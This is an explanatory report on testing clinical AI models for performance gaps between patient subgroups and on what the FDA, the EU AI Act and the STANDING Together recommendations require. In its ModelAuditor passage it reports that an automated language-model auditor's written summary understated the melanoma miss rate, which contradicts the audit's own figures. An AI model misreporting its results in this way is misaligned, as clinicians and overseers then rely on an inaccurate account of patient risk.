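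Pfohl and colleagues tried both kinds of check on American census data. When they predicted high income, features explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups, and adding group membership as an input helped only a little. When they predicted enrolment in public health insurance, features generally did not explain the differences, and adding group membership improved predictions for nearly every group. The income model was also miscalibrated for people recorded as "Other". Adding group membership did not correct this, but training a separate model for them did.

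The method assumes that the trial's patients are representative and its labels are accurate. If patients in B reach the clinic only when very ill, or if doctors miss more of their illness, a controlled comparison can miss a real gap. A gap may also need action even if case mix fully explains it. In version 1, the model misses 30% of the sick patients in B, and those patients may need an additional test for mild disease.

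### Many comparisons and small combinations

A team that compares ten subgroups on two measures makes 20 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

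Such a correction makes real gaps harder to detect, so it is a poor choice for a safety check. It is better to require positive evidence that each group meets its limit than to release the model because no significant gap appeared. If every group has to pass, testing more groups does not raise the chance of releasing a model that is unsafe for one of them. But good models will fail more often. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten independent groups, it has only a 35% chance of passing in all of them.

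Combinations of attributes need even larger trials. If women over 65 in group B make up 5% of admissions, estimating the model's sensitivity for them to within 5 percentage points would take 98,400 consecutive patients. A statistical model that also uses data from similar groups can make the estimates more stable, but it pulls an unusual group's result towards the average and may hide the failure the team is looking for. The team should list any combination with too few patients as untested.

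Some of the patients a model serves worst may not share any recorded attribute. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used an algorithm to search 223,228 chest X-rays for groups in which a model performed unusually well or badly at recognising an enlarged heart. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 90% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information. The researchers could often interpret the groups using details of the patient, the scan or the model. But any search for the worst group will also pick up chance variation, so a hospital should confirm a discovered group on new patients before acting on it.

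### When outcomes are known only for tested patients

If the hospital cannot give anyone a reference test, it can fall back on the estimator that Ulichney and Coston designed, which uses outcomes from tested patients at another hospital. In simplified notation:

estimated error = average of μ(X) over the new hospital's patients + average of w(X) × (L − μ(X)) over the original hospital's patients

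L is the model's actual error for a patient, and μ(X) is the expected error for patients with features X. The analyst estimates μ(X) from tested patients. The weight w(X) is zero for untested patients, and for tested patients it corrects for the new mix of patients and the chance of being tested.

Suppose the original hospital has 1,600 patients, 400 old and 1,200 young. Doctors tested 100 of the old patients and 600 of the young. The model is wrong about 30% of old patients and 10% of young ones. Half the patients at the new hospital are old, so the model's true error rate there is 20%.

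| Method | Estimated error at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| Average over tested patients | 12.9% |
| Correct only for who was tested | 15.0% |
| Correct only for the new mix of patients | 16.7% |
| Correct for both | 20.0% |

The second part of the formula protects against mistakes in μ. If the analyst wrongly expects an error of 25% for old patients, the first part gives 17.5%. The tested old patients' errors average 5 points more than expected, and each of these patients counts 8 times, so the second part adds the missing 2.5 points.

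The estimator requires that risk be equal at both hospitals and that testing depend only on recorded features. It also requires that every kind of patient had some chance of being tested, and that no kind is common at the new hospital but almost absent from the original one. The data can partly show whether these last two conditions are violated.

The researchers first simulated outcomes for intensive care patients so they knew the true error. Their estimator was the least biased at the three hospitals whose patients differed from the original patients. However, a method that corrected only one problem had a similar typical error at two of these hospitals.

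They then used real laboratory results, such as signs of heart damage, which existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. For a marker of heart failure at two of the hospitals, the uncorrected estimate was well below the fully corrected one. Nobody knows which estimate was closer to the truth, since the untested patients have no results. In further simulations, every method became biased when doctors ordered tests for unrecorded reasons or when patients with the same features had different risks at different hospitals.

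Both are common in medicine. A doctor may order a test because a patient looks grey, which the record has no field for. The estimator is therefore most useful for rejecting a poor model early or for planning a silent trial. Testing a random sample of untested local patients gives firmer evidence. The same formula can use these results, and each patient's chance of being tested is then known.

### What RISED and ModelAuditor caught

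Several teams have tried to package these checks. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents software that tests whether small changes in the inputs alter decisions, whether performance differs between subgroups, how many patients change category when the threshold moves, and whether the model runs fast enough and gives consistent explanations. The software also compares scores with a separate measure of medical need, but only as a diagnostic. On the main measures, a model passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the safe side of the limit and fails if the whole interval is on the other side. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

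That three-way rule is the best part of the framework because it prevents a small trial from being taken as reassurance. Bellibatlu and colleagues applied it to models they had trained on one synthetic and six public datasets. On a 2024 American health survey, a heart disease model had an overall AUROC of 0.84, but the gap between its best- and worst-served subgroups was 0.33. Two of the racial groups had only about 14 and 26 people in the test set, but even without them the gap was 0.22, far above the limit of 0.05. On another survey, with 820 people in the test set, the gap was 0.075 and the result was inconclusive.

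Failing some of the framework's checks is weak evidence of a problem with the model. The measured gap between the best and worst groups grows with the number of groups, even when the model serves them all equally. With five equally served groups and a standard error of 3 points in each, the expected gap is about 7 points, which is above the limit. The threshold test moves the threshold from 50% to as low as 10% and fails the model if more than a tenth of patients change category. Many useful models would fail because far more patients have a risk above 10% than above 50%. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe their limits as starting values that users should adjust. They did not test the framework on a model in clinical use, so it is unknown whether it would have prevented harm.

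*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, which automates part of the work for image models. A language model prompts the user to say where the hospital will use the image model, then chooses metrics and simulates changes such as dim lighting or blur. An audit takes less than ten minutes and costs under 50 cents.

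The researchers tried the tool on a prize-winning melanoma model, specifying that rural clinics would photograph patients with smartphones. In the tool's tests, modest changes in brightness lowered the model's sensitivity from 59% to 47%, the model worked best when the lesion was centred, and its predictions were overconfident. On a collection of less carefully framed photographs, the model's AUROC fell by more than 15%. This supports the general warning, but those photographs differed in many ways at once, so the result does not confirm that lighting was the cause.

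The audit's written summary seriously understated how many melanomas the model would miss. It gave the figure as one in three, but a sensitivity of 47% means more than half. Someone therefore needs to check an automated report against its own numbers.

Kuhn and Buettner also report that retraining models using the tool's advice recovered 15% to 25% of the performance lost at new sites. They did not report results by demographic subgroup. Their tool can be used to look for possible problems before a silent trial, but it tests only the changes in its catalogue. It would have missed the file-format fault in the kidney model unless someone had thought to simulate that change.

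### From result to decision

Each result of the silent trial should lead to a decision that the hospital agreed on beforehand.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every subgroup's interval is within the limits, and predicted risks match outcomes | Release, and keep monitoring |
| The model ranks patients well in every subgroup, but its risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate, then test on new patients |
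| The model clearly passes for some subgroups or clinics and clearly fails for others | Restrict release to those that pass while repairing the model for the others |
| A subgroup's interval includes the limit | Collect more patients, or improve the model if the result is close to the limit |
| A subgroup still fails after correction, the model is no better than current care, or the labels are unreliable | Reject |

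Suppose the trial in the region includes 16,400 patients. The model flags 471 of the 574 sick patients in A, a sensitivity of 82% with an interval of 79% to 85%. It flags 187 of the 246 in B, or 76%, with an interval of 71% to 81%. If the limit is 75%, A passes, but the result for B is inconclusive because its interval includes 75%. Extending the trial may not help, and improving the model would probably be quicker. If the true sensitivity in B is 76%, the team would need about 7,000 sick patients from B to have just a 50% chance of confirming that it exceeds 75%.

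The correction should address the specific problem found in the model. *KAISEN* (2026) compared two corrections on synthetic data. Choosing new thresholds reduced the equalized odds gap in all 48 test runs, by 0.285 on average. Recalibrating each group's predicted risks improved calibration but was as likely to widen that gap as to narrow it. A hospital whose model is miscalibrated in group B should therefore not expect recalibration to equalise the error rates.

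### Continuing the checks after release

Once doctors see the model's output and test flagged patients more often, measured sensitivity can rise even if the model has not improved. Testing a small random sample of unflagged patients in each subgroup makes it possible to correct this bias.

Outcomes also arrive slowly. With 1,000 patients a month in the region, only about 15 would be sick patients from B, so a monthly estimate of the model's sensitivity in B would have a margin of error of 20 percentage points. The hospital can pool results over longer periods and meanwhile watch for changes it can detect without diagnoses, such as changes in the mix of patients, the share of missing values, the file formats and the share of each subgroup that the model flags.

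Subasri and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of early warning at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicted inpatient deaths. Their system looked for shifts in patient data without waiting for outcomes, and retraining the model when the system detected a shift improved performance during the covid-19 pandemic. Because a retrained model is a new model, a hospital should run it silently beside the old one and check its performance in each subgroup before switching.

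## What regulators and standards require as evidence

A hospital can use a silent trial to measure how a model performs on its own patients, but the trial won't show whose records the model was trained on or who labelled them. The hospital has to rely on what the developer has told a regulator or made public for that information.

### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a clinical model as a medical device usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The most detailed official advice on what to submit is the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on January 7, 2025.

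The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA's website marked it "not for implementation" in July. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as a second-tier priority. On October 1, 2026, the agency made it a top priority for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The agency's draft on pulse oximeters, which would allow some difference in accuracy by skin tone, is a second-tier priority.

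Even the final version will not bind companies. "Should" in FDA guidance means that the agency recommends something, and a company can take another approach if it satisfies the underlying law. The draft still gives a good idea of what reviewers look for:

| Subject | What the company should describe | Fault this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sites, dates, rules for including patients, and known limitations | Patients missing because of where or how the company collected data |
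| Reference standard (the best available evidence of each patient's true condition) | How the company established it, how uncertain it is, and how much clinicians disagreed | Label bias |
| Independence | How the company kept the test data away from the model's developers, and which sites supplied them | Shortcuts shared by the training and test data |
| Representativeness | Disease severity, demographics, equipment and sites, compared with the intended patients | A mismatch with the deployment distribution |
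| Subgroup results | Performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site and equipment | A good average that hides a bad result |

Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. The FDA considers a single test site inadequate in most cases and suggests that three or more American sites in different regions may be appropriate. It also recommends varied settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital. A company that tests its model on patients abroad should explain how those patients compare with American patients in demographics, disease and medical care.

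The draft's requirements for subgroup size are weaker. A company that makes a specific claim about a subgroup needs enough patients to support it statistically. Otherwise, it only has to make an effort to include "reasonable numbers" from each subgroup. Suppose a company tests a model on 300 patients, 10% of whom are in group B, and 20% of each group have the disease. Group B then has only six patients with the disease. If the model detects all six, the company can report a sensitivity of 100% in B, although the true figure could be as low as 54%, as with the six girls in the kidney trial.

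If the company has no demographic data, it should explain why the data are missing, why the evidence is adequate without them, and how it has controlled the resulting risk. Poor performance in a subgroup can lead to a narrower intended use. In the running example, the FDA might authorise the model only for patients in A.

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025), covers plans in which a company describes changes to a model before making them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission each time. A developer who expects to retrain a model on more records from group B could include that step in the plan, along with the tests the new version must pass.

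### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. It treats a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it. Article 10 sets out the duties on data for high-risk systems that learn from data:

- The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose.
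- They must have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used.
- They must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, to the extent that the intended purpose requires.
- The company must look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

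These duties apply to training, validation and testing data. In the AI Act, "validation data" are mainly the data that developers use to tune a model, while the FDA uses "validation" for the final test. A company that applies to both EU and US authorities should check these terms before reusing the same description.

The requirement that data be "sufficiently representative" sets no numerical threshold. The developer in the running example could argue that 1,000 records are enough for a model to learn how the disease looks in group B. An assessor could reply that group B makes up 10% of the records but 30% of the region's patients. Who is right depends on the purpose, because "representative" has several meanings. The requirement that data suit the setting of use is more concrete. If the developer trained the model on hospital inpatients, it would have to explain why inpatient records suit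 clinics where doctors assess patients on arrival.

Article 10 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, which were due to start on August 2, 2027. They now start on August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Another law firm, CMS, confirms that this date covers medical devices. Emergency triage systems are on a separate list of high-risk uses, whose duties start on December 2, 2027. The European Union says compliance is more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and national systems for assessing products were slow to be set up.

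The European Commission can still limit duties under the AI Act where product law already gives equivalent protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. Orrick reports that the Commission must clarify these limits by August 2, 2028, the day the duties begin for medical devices. Manufacturers may have little time to adapt to the final rules. Developers would be unwise to wait for those rules before collecting data, because recruiting patients from a group missing from the data can take years.

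### When a company may use ethnicity to look for bias

A developer cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing patients' ethnicity. EU data protection law bans the processing of such data unless an exception applies. The ban covers "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, genetic data and health data, but not age or sex.

The AI Act provides an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only companies that supply high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved it to a new article and extended it to the organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, and to suppliers and users of other AI systems. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets six conditions:

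1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or can see the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
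6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The processing must also be strictly necessary. In a January 2026 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping that test, according to the National Law Review. For users of high-risk systems, and for suppliers and users of other systems, the possible bias must also be likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

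The fourth and fifth conditions could complicate some fairness checks. If five clinics pool their results for group B, they cannot rely on this exception to send one another patients' ethnicity. Each clinic could instead count its own sick patients in B and how many of them the model detected, then share only the totals, although very small totals might still identify someone. Deleting ethnicity after a correction makes it harder to check whether the gap comes back, so a hospital should plan its follow-up tests before it sets a retention period.

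The exception covers only finding and correcting bias. A developer who wants to use ethnicity as an input to the finished model needs another legal basis. Health data are also a special category, and the exception does not cover every use of health records in training. The extension to hospitals allows a hospital to check a model for bias by ethnic group, but the article does not require it to.

### The STANDING Together recommendations

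Regulators decide whether a company can sell a device, but the people who created the dataset used to build it may never deal with a regulator. The dataset may have been in circulation for years before any company used it. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 recommendations, called STANDING Together, for both dataset creators and users.

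The first part asks dataset creators to document what a dataset contains and what its limitations are. The second part is meant to help people who use datasets to develop or evaluate AI find and reduce biases that could worsen health inequalities. They should decide in advance which groups may be at risk, test the tool's performance in those groups, and consider how well the data fit the population in which they will use it.

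The team drafted 30 items from a systematic review and an expert survey, then refined them through repeated votes. In the first round, 194 people from 25 countries voted and commented. The second round had 106 participants, and the third, on a single late addition, had 71. At a final meeting, 26 people considered 32 items and removed three. A committee of 12 patients and members of the public advised throughout, and the team tried the draft on datasets for COVID-19, mammography and heart failure. Including consultations and interviews, more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed.

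This support is broad, but it comes from people who chose to take part, and it does not show that following the recommendations makes models fairer. Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist.

Groups can disappear from a dataset when its creators merge a small group into "other" or "mixed", or delete patients who fit none of the available categories, such as people who are neither male nor female in a dataset with only those two options. Reporting age and gender separately can also hide the absence of older women. A statement that lists only the groups present misses these people, so it should also say whom the creators merged, removed or never reached.

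A developer who uses the data in a new population then has to ask whether the model will serve patients like those missing from the data. The absence of people over 80 is irrelevant for a children's hospital but could matter a great deal for the region in the running example.

### A good and a poor dataset statement

The table shows two invented statements about the 10,000 records in the running example.

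| Subject | Poor statement | Good statement |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | A large and diverse population | 10,000 adults aged 40 or over with chest pain: 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B |
| Source | Leading hospitals | Two named city hospitals, 2021 to 2024; consecutive patients, assessed on arrival |
| Missing patients | No information | Only five women over 80 in group B; no patients from rural clinics; 400 others excluded because their group was unknown |
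| Labels | Confirmed by doctors | Based on a blood test, which doctors ordered for 80% of A and 40% of B; untested patients marked "not tested" |
| Equipment | Standard monitors | Make and model of each monitor, with the file format |
| Use | Suitable for predicting risk | Not tested in regions where more than 10% of patients are in B; not suitable for estimating how common the disease is in B |

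The good statement gives the regional health service the information it needs to act, which the poor statement leaves out. The service can calculate that B's share of the records is a third of its share of the region's patients. It can also see that doctors tested patients in B half as often, so buying more records from the same hospitals would not correct the labels. Its engineers can check whether the region's monitors produce the same kind of file.

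A good statement of a dataset's limitations makes the dataset look worse than a vague statement would, so a careless buyer might prefer the vague one. Alderman and colleagues want readers to value an honest account of limitations and to count its absence against the dataset.

### What companies and researchers actually report

Several audits have found that the public record is much closer to the poor statement. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. Only 17 summaries mentioned that the company had considered performance in demographic subgroups. Among the 71 that gave the number of patients or cases in the test, the median was 300, the same as in the example above.

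*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger audit, produced similar results. It examined 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the device summaries reported race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not report the age of the patients studied.

These figures cover only public information. A company may have given the FDA subgroup results that its public summary omits, so a missing result does not mean that nobody ran the test. But a hospital choosing between devices has only the summary and whatever the seller agrees to share. The FDA's draft would help because it recommends that each summary describe the demographics of the training data, the test data and the intended patients.

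Academic papers have also often omitted patient demographics. Daneshjou, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets and Algorithms*, reviewed 70 studies of AI for skin disease. Fourteen described the race or ethnicity of patients in at least one dataset. Only seven gave any information about skin tone, a striking omission for technology that analyzes images of skin. The review predates STANDING Together, so it cannot show whether reporting has improved since.

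### Should regulators review training data before approval?

In *Introducing a Fairness Checkpoint for Data Quality and Evidence During Regulatory Review*, Shabani and Rahimzadeh (2025) argue that regulators should assess the fairness of training data before approving a device. Ethics boards and data access committees already examine how researchers collect and use patients' records. But regulators rarely see those reviews and do not explicitly consider fairness when they judge the clinical evidence. The paper discusses three ways to add a fairness checkpoint to existing procedures.

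The main objection to requirements on training data is that patients are affected by a model's predictions, whatever data it learned from. A model may work well for everyone despite being trained on an unbalanced dataset, and a proportional dataset does not guarantee that the model will work for a small group. On this view, a regulator should test the model on the intended patients and let the developer choose the training data. The argument for judging representativeness by results is similar.

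Test results are convincing only if the test data are sound. The FDA points out that a model that is right for the wrong reason is particularly hard to spot when its training and test data share the same confounder. For example, if every cancer image in both sets contains a ruler, a model that recognises rulers will pass the test. Reviewers can't detect this from the results alone, but they might if they know how the company collected both datasets.

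Checking proportions alone can also miss errors in the diagnoses. If the developer recruits until 30% of the records come from group B, the dataset matches the region and would pass a simple representativeness check, even if doctors still miss a quarter of the sick patients in B. A performance test that treats the doctors' diagnoses as the truth would not reveal those patients either. To find them, someone has to ask how the developer established who was sick.

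A checkpoint also needs a definition of fairness, but Shabani and Rahimzadeh acknowledge that no single definition is in general use. They note that technical work often aims for equal outcomes across groups, whereas fair care has to allow for real differences in health. For example, a regulator that required demographic parity could reject a model for flagging older patients at a higher rate, even if the disease is more common among them.

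Companies worry more about duplication and delay. McCarty (2025) reports in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two trade associations have complained that the FDA's draft partly repeats existing guidance. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. Its comment does not directly address a fairness checkpoint, but the same concern applies to one.

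The cost of a checkpoint would depend on what it required. A company that has managed its data properly should already know its sites, exclusions and labelling rules, so writing them down is cheap. Finding some 250 sick patients from every subgroup to estimate sensitivity precisely is expensive. Delay also harms patients if the model is better than current care. But if a model is approved without subgroup evidence, hospitals have to pay to find out whether it works in B, and patients in B are treated before anyone knows.

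Requiring developers to disclose their data and labels and to test performance in each important subgroup seems easier to defend than setting a pass mark for the training data. Neither approach would have caught the fault in the kidney model, which failed because a hospital's new images were in a different file format. A regulator can examine the evidence available at approval, but it cannot test the device in every hospital where doctors will later use it.
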